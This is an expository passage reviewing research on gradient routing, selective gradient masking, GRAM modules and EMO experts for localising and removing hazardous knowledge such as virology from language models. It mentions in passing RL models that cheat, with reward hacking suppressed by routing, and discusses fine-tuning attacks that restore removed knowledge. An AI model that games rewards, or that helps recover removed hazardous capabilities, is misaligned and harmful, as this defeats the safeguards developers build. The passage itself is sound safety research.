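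In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning. They found that routing only the cheating that a monitor had flagged also suppressed forms of cheating that the monitor missed.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made two changes to the method and called the result selective gradient masking. One is to mask the gradients of weights instead of activations, which stops the leak through B's output weight in the two-neuron example. This also disturbs training less. If the input $x$ came from an earlier layer, masking B's activation would change the gradient of $x$ from $-2$ to $-1$, so every earlier weight would receive the wrong gradient. Masking the weights' gradients happens after backpropagation has finished,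 so each weight that may change receives its correct gradient.

The other change makes the network less dependent on the reserved weights, or forget parameters. On text that clearly belongs to the retain set, the model runs with those weights at zero and has to learn to manage without them:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as forget | ordinary | forget parameters only |
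| labelled as retain | forget parameters at zero | all the others |
| unlabelled | ordinary | all |

After training, the researchers set the forget parameters to zero permanently.

They first tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. The forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each layer. However much of the Spanish text they left unlabelled, the new method removed more Spanish and kept more English than the original form of gradient routing. It also removed more Spanish than data filtering whenever any labels were missing, but kept less English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the resulting model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

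To measure how much Spanish still got into the other weights, Shilov and colleagues found how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict it equally well:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed model's training data}}$$

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the routed model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

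In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Across four model sizes starting at 8 million parameters, larger models had lower leakage. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text, with the largest training on about eight times as much as the smallest, so their lower percentage doesn't mean they learned less Spanish.

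The true leakage may also be higher. An ablated model can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities and so appear to have lost more of its Spanish ability than it has. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting each token's score after training, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also an easy case, because much of its vocabulary differs from English.

The researchers also tested absorption more directly in the same model. With all masks off, they measured the gradients each language produced, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish mostly affected the forget parameters, and affected them much more than English did, as expected under absorption. But both languages produced gradients of similar size in the other weights. Since little usable Spanish seems to have accumulated there, Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates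 matters as well as their size. The measurement supports the idea that the forget parameters absorb unlabelled Spanish, but it doesn't show that the other weights stop responding to it.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A harder test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's own classifier placed under biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The forget parameters were one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. Articles on other subjects can also contain biology, so some of the biology was unlabelled from the start.

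Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with two filtered ones. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation. The penalties were:

| Test text | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
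|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models were trained on more non-biology text in the time saved on biology. For general knowledge, the paper also reports a 6% penalty for routing. The original form of gradient routing had a far larger penalty, and its final loss was about equal to the weakly filtered model's loss just 20% of the way through training.

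These figures compare an ablated model with an ordinary one, so they combine the effects of the unusual training and the ablation. Comparing the same model before and after ablation is a better test of the module. Before ablation, the biology penalty was already 85%. The ablation therefore took the model from what an ordinary one learns with 15% of the computation to what it learns with 1%. The model had never learned most of the missing biology, probably because so few weights could be updated on the biology articles.

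A looser version is better evidence that routing can put a function in a chosen place. It reserved 256 MLP units per layer, and let biology articles also change the token vectors and the output weights of every MLP. Before ablation, the model knew a fair amount of biology and was about as good as an ordinary model on other subjects. It lost most of its biology knowledge when the researchers removed the reserved units, and its biology penalty rose from 30% to 88%. It still knew more biology than the filtered models, so the function wasn't completely inside the module.

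### Knowledge close to the target

The experimenter decides where the module goes, so its location is known. The remaining questions are how much of the function stays outside the module and how much else goes into it. The 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment suggests that quite a lot else goes into it. The weak filter, which just leaves the biology articles out of training, gives a 7% penalty on those subjects, so routing must account for most of the remaining 31 points.

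Absorption is a plausible cause of the routed model's weaker performance on subjects close to biology. When a medical article explains some cell biology, the forget parameters help to predict it, so the rest of the network learns less of it. The labels don't mark where biology ends. Shilov and colleagues regard part of this effect as desirable, since a filter that leaves in medical articles also leaves in the biology in them. At any given loss on these neighbouring subjects, the routed model had learned less biology than either filtered model.

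In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) examined the internal representations of six models they had trained on Wikipedia. The training differed only in the share of steps that used gradient routing, which ranged from none to all. With more routing, the models' representations of biology moved further from those of other subjects, but only about two-thirds as far from those of the three neighbouring subjects. The representations of the neighbouring subjects also moved somewhat away from those of the rest of the retain set, although the routing had treated both groups the same way. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this drift is absorption too.

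They then left the forget parameters in place and tried to remove biology with three standard unlearning methods, without specifying where the routing had put it. For the same loss of biology, damage to the retain set in the models with the most routing was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model under two of the methods, and about three-quarters under the third. Damage to neighbouring subjects was also only a quarter as large under one method, but another showed no clear benefit there. The separation is therefore probably a real property of these networks, not just a result of ablating the parameters reserved for biology.

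*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 follow-up, gives one model several removable modules and extends the method to 5 billion parameters. In its account of the paper, Anthropic says that some capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### Relearning

A model that predicts biology badly might still contain the knowledge in a form that a little training can restore. To test this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each Wikipedia model on a mixture of half biology and half other text, until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. They included a model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which takes a finished model and trains it to scramble its activations on the forget set. The amounts of biology text needed were:

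| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The training set had about 137 million tokens of biology text, and restoring the routed model took roughly two-thirds that amount.

The routed model started with slightly worse general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the routed model's. The routed model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge was only superficially suppressed.

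The token counts depend heavily on how the fine-tuning is done. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tuned the learning rate and schedule for each model it attacked, and a one-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents caught up on medicine after only about 0.1 million tokens. *DETER* studied a different subject and different models, and it did not test selective gradient masking, but its result suggests that an attacker might need fewer than 92 million tokens. A better-tuned attack might also change the sevenfold advantage over RMU.

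Routing has to begin before the model learns the target subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added new experts to a mixture-of-experts model that already had hazardous knowledge, and applied the weight-masking rule so that new hazardous text would update those experts and not the original ones. With the new experts deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, because the rule had no effect on what the original experts had already learned. Gradient routing therefore produces trained-in modules rather than revealing latent ones.

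## Removable modules compared with models that never saw the data

Selective gradient masking gives a model one removable store of knowledge. A developer who wants to offer knowledge of virology to one customer and of nuclear physics to another needs several stores that can be removed in any combination. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio, worked with Anthropic to build such a model using a method they called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They compared each configuration with a separate model trained without the data for the removed modules.

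Comparing an ablated model with one that never saw the data is a stricter test than most of the ablations described so far, because it sets a standard for how much of the function should be left. A model trained on data filtered to exclude virology can still predict many of the words in a virology paper, because it has learned English and some chemistry, and the ablated model should do about as well. If the ablated model predicts virology better than the filtered one, some virology has probably stayed in the shared weights, or later layers are compensating for the missing module. If it does worse on other subjects, the separation has harmed the model's other abilities.

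### A core MLP and its modules

Each layer of a GRAM model has ordinary attention, a large core MLP, and one small MLP for each specialist domain. For an input $h$, the MLPs together produce

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label on the text determines which module is on, and afterwards the operator decides.

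Specialist text runs through the core and the matching module, and always trains the module. Ordinary text trains the core, usually with every module off. Three settings control the rest:

- The auxiliary factor is how often the model sees text from a given specialist domain. Raising it gives the module more practice but leaves less time for ordinary text, because the total computation is fixed.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that specialist text also trains the shared weights, which include attention as well as the core MLP.
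- The core robustness is the probability that a random module is on, and learning, while the model trains on ordinary text.

### The compute ratio

A rise of 0.2 nats in the loss may be trivial in one domain and serious in another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training time. Their baseline is an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on all the data. For each domain, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps:

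$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach any particular loss. If a model's final loss is $\ell$ and the baseline's is $\ell_{\text{base}}$, then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the model is as good as the baseline was halfway through its training.

Suppose $s_0$ is 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the baseline finishes with a loss of 3.0 on virology. The ratio then simplifies to $(3.0/\ell)^{10}$, so a model with a loss of 3.2 scores 0.52. In a domain where $\alpha$ is 0.2, the exponent is 5, and the same two losses give 0.72. A model with a lower loss than the baseline's final loss scores above 1, but calculating that score requires extending the curve beyond the end of the baseline's training.

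### Stories with a topic removed

The first experiment used two million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core data. The model had 26 million parameters. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained one filtered model on the core topics alone and four more on the core topics plus a different one of the four module topics each.

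They also tried four alternatives. MaxEnt takes a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) starts from a model trained only on core topics, freezes it, and adds a small set of trainable weights for each extra topic. Full finetuning also starts from a core-only model, but trains a separate copy of all its weights for each extra topic. DEMix, the older design with separate experts, has no shared core MLP. The average compute ratios over three training runs were:

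| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full finetuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering differ by no more than 0.02 in any column, which is within the margin of error. On removed topics, GRAM's ratio of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 of the filtered models, which were trained on no stories about those topics, so it is not evidence that the removal failed. Most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories, so there was little more for the ablation to remove.

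In one sample, a boy called Samuel hears a whirring noise outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, he meets a small glowing alien. With the module off, he finds tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model's story also includes a robot. The text stays fluent, whereas Cloud and colleagues' routed model produces broken sentences.

For the last column, Roland and colleagues briefly finetuned each model on a small sample of stories about the removed topics. MaxEnt's ratio returned almost to the baseline's, so MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. GRAM and the filtered models recovered by the same modest amount. DEMix scores lowest on removed topics, but only because it scores poorly on everything, so a low score on those topics means little unless the scores in the other columns are high.

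The filtered models are a benchmark for the whole procedure. Measuring selectivity also requires comparing the same GRAM model with and without its module. With the settings used here, the core ratio was about 0.93 whether one module was on or none. Removing a module lowered the ratio on its own topic by roughly 0.19, so the removal would easily meet the Command A+ study's one-third limit, at least for damage to the core topics.

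### What the settings trade off

Raising the auxiliary spread improved the model's predictions but weakened the separation. With core robustness at 0.5, the two extremes were:

| Auxiliary spread | Core | Retained | Removed | Removed, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At a spread of 1, nothing stops the shared weights from learning the specialist topics, but removing a module still lowers the ratio from 1.04 to 0.89. Having a module on mainly for its own topic seems to be enough for it to learn some of that topic. Finetuning then reverses about half of this drop, bringing the ratio to 0.97, close to the baseline's. At a spread of 0, finetuning also reverses about half of the drop, but the ratio reaches only 0.78, probably because the shared weights had learned less of the topic before finetuning.

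The core robustness setting affects how well the core works with modules on or off. When it is set to 0, no module is on for ordinary text during training, and switching one on afterwards lowers the core ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the core does about equally well with or without a module. At 1, some module is always on during training, so the core comes to depend on it, and the core ratio drops to 0.79 when all the modules are off. Ghosal and colleagues had found the same kind of dependence in their work on memorisation. Raising core robustness from 0 to 1 also lowers the retained ratio from 1.05 to 0.92, because the modules become less specialised.

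In the main experiments of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights were frozen only part of the time when the model read specialist text, since the spread was 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for the larger models. The paper also gives a simpler description, in which those weights are always frozen on specialist text.

Roland and colleagues also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20. The core ratio stayed at about 0.88 and the retained ratio at about 0.9. The ratio for removed topics rose modestly as modules were added, but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. The specialist topics always made up 20% of the training text, so each topic's share fell from 5% to 1%. Roland and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller amount of data per topic, but the experiment can't rule out that modules are harder to keep separate when there are more of them.

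### Four specialist domains

Stories about aliens and stories about deadlines differ mainly in their subject, so they are fairly easy to separate. The next model had 800 million parameters and trained mostly on educational web pages and computer code. Its four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. Each domain supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. The core data also included general scientific papers, processed the same way as the specialist papers. Without them, a module might have seemed to hold knowledge of virology when it had mostly learned the layout of a journal article.

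GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on core, retained and removed domains, and resisted finetuning about as well. Producing the five configurations took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM.

The close match on removed domains is surprising because the shared weights were trained on so much specialist text. For virology, the auxiliary factor was 3 and the spread was 0.5. If a factor of 3 means three times as many batches, the shared weights trained on the equivalent of one and a half passes through the virology papers. Yet without the module, the model did about as poorly on virology as a model never trained on those papers. The likely reason is absorption, since the virology module was always on for those batches.

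The modules also work at partial strength. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number increased, the ratio for that domain rose steadily, reaching about 0.98 for virology, while the core ratio stayed close to 1. This is direct evidence of selectivity in all four domains. But the core ratio is a single average over web pages, code and papers, so it would hardly change if removing the virology module damaged the model's knowledge of, say, immunology.

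LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment, and its separation is guaranteed. The frozen model never saw the specialist data, so deleting the added weights restores the original model exactly. In smaller models, Roland and colleagues also tried GRAM's training procedure with low-rank modules, and LoRA's procedure with small MLPs. The results depended on the procedure and hardly at all on the type of module, so the separation comes from controlling what each part learns.

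With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained in that configuration, whereas LoRA became worse in every domain. Four modules that can be combined freely give 16 configurations, each of which would otherwise need its own model trained on filtered data.

Filtering, LoRA and GRAM also differed when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this in a model with 400 million parameters by hiding the labels on half of the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as ordinary text, while GRAM trained all its weights on it with every module on. With all modules removed, GRAM's ratio on the specialist domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two, and its core ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99.

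This is the clearest advantage over filtering, but it required a different design, with modules an eighth of their usual relative size. Also, which documents lacked labels didn't depend on their content. A real classifier would probably miss the documents hardest to classify, such as a farming manual with a chapter on animal viruses, and these may be the ones a module is least likely to absorb. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as future work.

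### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the largest experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, with about 20 training tokens per parameter and the specialist data fixed at 1% of the core data. At each size, they compared GRAM with one filtered model whose training data included virology but not the other three domains.

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. For both methods, the ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. A small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns facts about nuclear physics that only nuclear physics papers contain, so missing those papers hurts its performance more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found a similar trend for filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It is still an open question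 whether the trend holds for models of biological sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size, and a large model a third of the way through training may well be better at physics than a small one that has finished.

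Resistance to finetuning also improved with model size, but partly because the test became easier to pass. Every model was finetuned on the same amount of data, while the training data grew about a hundredfold. A determined attacker with a large model would presumably use more finetuning data.

The results for the largest models are also less certain, because there was only one training run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's retained ratio at 5 billion is misleadingly high because of a change in how the program combined gradients from different kinds of text. In a test at 200 million parameters, that change alone raised the retained ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 but lowered the removed ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69, so it probably doesn't affect the main trend.

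### Knowledge that the core can supply

Matching a filtered model is good evidence that a module holds what its domain's data taught, but weaker evidence that the model loses an ability when the module is removed. Finding a flaw in a computer network takes some of the same reasoning as fixing an ordinary program, and a model that has never read a security paper may still have that reasoning. GRAM would then match the filtered model, and both would keep the skill. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so their results don't show how much practical ability was lost in each domain.

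A reader raised a version of this problem in the discussion of Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post, asking whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge. The reply was that the same objection applies to filtering, and that removal still helps. A model that needs large amounts of virology in its prompt is more expensive to misuse, and the developer of a closed model can monitor the prompt. This is a reasonable defence of removal as a safeguard, but it implies that the capability may be partly recoverable from the core.

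Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tested, fact by fact, what the core can supply. Their billion-parameter model was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each article switched on its own 100 neurons per layer from a pool of 8,000, alongside 500 that were always on. To remove an article, they ran the model with the neurons of the most similar other article, and they compared the result with a model retrained without the removed article.

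The two models agreed well. Facts that the retrained model couldn't predict mostly disappeared from the other model, and facts that the retrained model could infer from other articles mostly survived. This is more informative than a match in average loss, since two models can have the same loss but predict different facts correctly. But the removable unit here is a combination of neurons, and each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles. Two randomly chosen articles have roughly a 70% chance of sharing at least one neuron in a given layer. Permanently deleting one article's neurons could affect many other articles. The Wikipedia tests only switched between combinations, so they didn't test this.

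Damage to neighbouring subjects is easier to see in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the October 2026 study that moved hazardous knowledge into new experts in finished models. In the biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a general exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost marks. One model, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% on these subjects and 83.2% on the rest after removing the experts and then cleaning up with RMU. With RMU alone, it scored 85.8% and 84.2%. The two methods' averages over all subjects differed by only 3.5 points, so GRAM's single core ratio isn't enough to rule out local damage.

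The same study bears on whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which Roland and colleagues left open. After ordinary instruction training, removing the new experts still lowered scores on the hazardous subjects by 11 to 39 points, depending on the model and subject. Removing an equal number of random experts had almost no effect, though this was tested in only one model, before instruction training. These results are encouraging for GRAM, but the study used a different method and has no filtered models for comparison, because the original models had already learned the hazardous material.

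Relearning can be even harder than it is for a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it to predict medical text badly. At a billion parameters, it needed over 20 times as much medical text as an ordinary filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. A developer worried about misuse might prefer that model, but the ordinary filtered model is still the right standard for separability, because a clean removal should leave nothing behind, and this training adds a resistance to learning medicine.

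### What is inside a module

GRAM controls which data trains a module but does not constrain how the module represents what it learns. The virology module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the entire story model. It also depends on the core's attention and general knowledge of language, so by the definition used here it is necessary but not sufficient for some of the model's virology knowledge.

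Roland and colleagues looked at which words become harder to predict when a module is off. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, the loss rose mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammatical words. The filtered model also did poorly on these kinds of words. Roland and colleagues chose the sentences as illustrations, so the results only suggest where the module matters, and they don't explain how it works. Finding out whether the module stores separate facts about viruses or a general method for reasoning about them would require analyzing its internals, as with any other MLP.

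## Training experts to specialise by document or by cognitive domain

GRAM has no router, so an operator must decide which modules a text needs. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has a router, but its experts rarely work as modules, and in Command A+ only the Arabic family clearly did. Two groups have changed the training so that the router and experts divide the work more usefully. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes all tokens in a document share a small pool of experts. A group led from EPFL, a Swiss university, trains four experts, each corresponding to a network in the human brain.

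### One pool of experts for each document

A standard mixture-of-experts model routes each token to experts independently. According to Ai2's *EMO* (2026), which introduces a model of the same name, the experts then often specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions or punctuation. Every document contains prepositions, so even a narrow task uses most of the experts.

EMO relies on the fact that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. If $p_{t,e}$ is the probability that the router gives expert $e$ on token $t$, and the document has $T$ tokens, then

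$$\bar p_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,e}, \qquad \text{pool} = \text{Top}_d(\bar p)$$

The pool is the $d$ experts with the highest average probability. Each token still picks its own experts, but only from the pool.

Suppose there are four experts, each token uses one of them, and the pool size is 2. A very short document about medicine might give these probabilities:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
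|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vaccine" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "trial" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The pool is experts 1 and 2, so the word "the", which would have gone to expert 3, has to go to expert 1. In a document about football, the pool might be experts 2 and 4, and "the" would go to one of those. This makes it hard for any expert to specialise in "the" and easier for one to specialise in medicine, without anyone having to label documents by topic.

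### Load balancing and the size of the pool

The rule conflicts with another part of the training. A router left to itself may send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_{e=1}^{n} f_e P_e$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the share of routing choices that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the average probability the router gives it. Many programs compute the penalty over a small batch that contains only a few documents. If there are ten experts and the batch is one document whose tokens use a pool of four experts equally, $f_e$ and $P_e$ are both 1/4 for those four, so the penalty is $10 \times 4 \times 1/16 = 2.5$. Spreading the same tokens evenly over all ten experts would lower it to 1. The penalty therefore pushes tokens out of the pool that EMO is designed to make them share.

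Ai2 solves this by computing $f_e$ over many documents together. If the documents' pools together use all ten experts equally, every $f_e$ is 1/10. The penalty is then 1 however narrow each document's pool is, because the probabilities $P_e$ add up to 1. Training with the small-batch penalty was unstable, and the global version fixed this.

Ai2 also varies the pool size at random during training, between 8 and all 128 experts. An experiment with smaller stakes than the main run shows why. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, when the model may use only some of its experts:

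| Pool size in training | 8 experts | 16 | 32 | 64 | all 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The model trained with a fixed pool did worse with all its experts than with 32, a quarter of them, because it had learned to work only with that number.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

Ai2 trained the main model on 1 trillion tokens. For each token, the model uses 8 of its 128 experts and 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters. Ai2 also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data, which is a better control than most methods in earlier sections have.

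With all its experts available, EMO roughly matched the standard model, apart from small losses on text-generation tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, 18.5% on the harder MMLU-Pro and 12.0% on GSM8K, so neither model is strong.

To test modularity, the researchers counted how often the router used each expert on a sample of a task, then kept the most-used experts and discarded the rest. For MMLU, they chose a separate subset of experts for each subject category using 40% of the questions, and tested it on the other 60%. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's average benchmark score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The standard model's average fell by about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

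EMO's MMLU score fell from 42.8% to 41.4% with 32 experts, 39.9% with 16 and 36.1% with 8. Guessing would score 25%, so EMO lost 8%, 16% and 38% of its original margin above chance. On GSM8K, the 16-expert subset lost nothing, either before or after fine-tuning.

In one problem, the model must calculate what Tom pays in a year for four car washes a month at $15 each. With 32 experts, EMO calculates $60 a month and then $720 a year, while the standard model stops at 60. With only 8 experts, EMO also stops at 60 but still writes sensible sentences, while the standard model produces a string of unrelated numbers.

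EMO's performance depends heavily on which experts are kept. With randomly chosen experts, it quickly fell to chance as the subsets shrank. About five examples of a task are enough to find good experts by counting how often the router uses each one. This selection method is much less likely to create a good result by accident than the mask search that found a circuit for Drori's nonsense task.

MMLU's "other" category collects questions that fit nowhere else, and the reported averages leave it out. In a shorter run on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, although they matched or beat such models on the named subjects. The researchers take this as a sign that the expert groups are specialised, since mixed questions would need several groups. I see no reason to doubt that, but a deployment that receives mixed questions would have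 the same problem.

### Health articles instead of prepositions

To see what the experts had specialised in, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by how the router assigned them to experts. Claude Code, an AI system, then named the groups. The standard model's groups got names such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's got names such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". In EMO, most of a document's tokens fell into the same group.

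Some of this follows from EMO's training rule, which requires the tokens of one document to share experts. But the rule doesn't require two different documents about health to share the same experts, so a comparison of 20 million web pages already labelled with 24 subjects is better evidence. Most pairs of subjects had a similarity in expert use above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, where related subjects were more alike than unrelated ones. The difference was clearest in later layers.

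These are still measurements of routing, which proved a poor guide to the effects of ablation in ordinary models.

### A sufficient subset may not be removable

An experiment that keeps 16 experts and discards the other 112 can test whether the 16 are sufficient for a task, but not whether they are necessary, because the discarded experts might have worked equally well. Engmann and colleagues found a lot of such redundancy in OLMoE. Random subsets of experts fail in EMO, which suggests that it has less redundancy, but a random subset also separates experts that trained together and may omit the ones that handle ordinary grammar.

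The test also doesn't measure selectivity. A subset that can solve maths problems must contain whatever the model needs to read the question and write a sentence, so removing the whole subset from the full model could harm performance on every other subject.

The subsets must overlap because their combined size exceeds the number of experts. The MMLU average covers 16 subject categories. If each category uses 32 of a layer's 128 experts, the average expert belongs to four subsets. Even with 16 experts per category, the average is two. The overlap matters a lot for deleting biology while keeping chemistry, though it is harmless for saving memory by loading only part of the model.

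The researchers suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for gambling in an application for children, or restrict access to the experts for biomedicine. But no published experiment seems to have removed one subject's experts from EMO and measured its performance on other subjects. This would be easy to do, since Ai2 has released both models. To remove biology, for example, the experimenter would probably want to pick the experts that biology uses much more than other subjects do, as the Command A+ study did, rather than the ones it uses most.

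### Converting a standard model late in training

An appendix experiment applied the pool rule to a standard model that had already trained on 1 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 50 billion tokens with the rule switched on. For comparison, the original EMO had the rule throughout and went through the same final stage. The MMLU scores without fine-tuning were:

| Experts kept | EMO | Converted standard model |
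|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With a quarter of the experts, the converted model lost 3.5 points and EMO lost 1.4. The unconverted standard model lost about 10 points on average across benchmarks, so a conversion stage about one-twentieth as long as the original training seems to have prevented much of the drop.

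This could mean that the standard model already had some latent modularity. Zhou and colleagues found that in ordinary models, the neurons for a given domain are concentrated in relatively few experts, so the router might mainly have had to learn to use those experts together. But training on 50 billion tokens is also enough to move much knowledge between experts. Freezing the experts and training only the router would help distinguish these explanations. If small subsets of experts then worked, the experts must already have been usable as groups in the standard model.

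### Four experts modelled on the brain

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, decided in advance what the experts should do. They started with finished language models and made four copies of every layer. Unlike the experts in most MoE models, each copy has its own attention as well as its own MLP. The router sends each token to one copy per layer, and the four copies correspond to networks that neuroscientists have mapped in the human brain:

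| Expert | Brain network | What engages the network |
|---|---|---|
| Language | language network | sentences, but not lists of meaningless words |
| Logic | multiple demand network | difficult problems, including maths |
| Social | theory of mind network | other people's beliefs and intentions |
| World | default mode network | memory, imagination and long stretches of discourse |

Copies of the same layer start out identical, so something has to make them differ. The researchers took 3,055 examples from 19 datasets, about a thousand each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Most datasets had no worked reasoning, so OpenAI's o1 model wrote it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then labelled each sentence of the reasoning with one of the four experts. Training had three stages:

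1. The experts learn from these examples, and each token goes to the expert named in its label.
2. The rest of the model stays frozen while the router learns to choose experts on the same examples.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no labels and no rule about which expert to use.

The third stage didn't erase the division, although it has about 300 times as many examples as the first and could easily have done so. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the router's choices hardly changed from the beginning of the stage to the end.

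Zhou and colleagues' results make this somewhat less surprising. In the MoE models they followed, the ranking of neurons by importance changed noticeably between neighbouring checkpoints during pre-training, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but barely changed during post-training, with correlations above 0.99. Instruction training may make changes too small to reorganise a model much.

### Removing the experts one at a time

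The researchers applied the method to five base models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo families, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They then removed one expert at a time and tested the model on GSM8K and a harder set of maths problems, on MMLU, and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

In the two Llama models, removing the logic expert greatly reduced maths scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert, but others depended on several.

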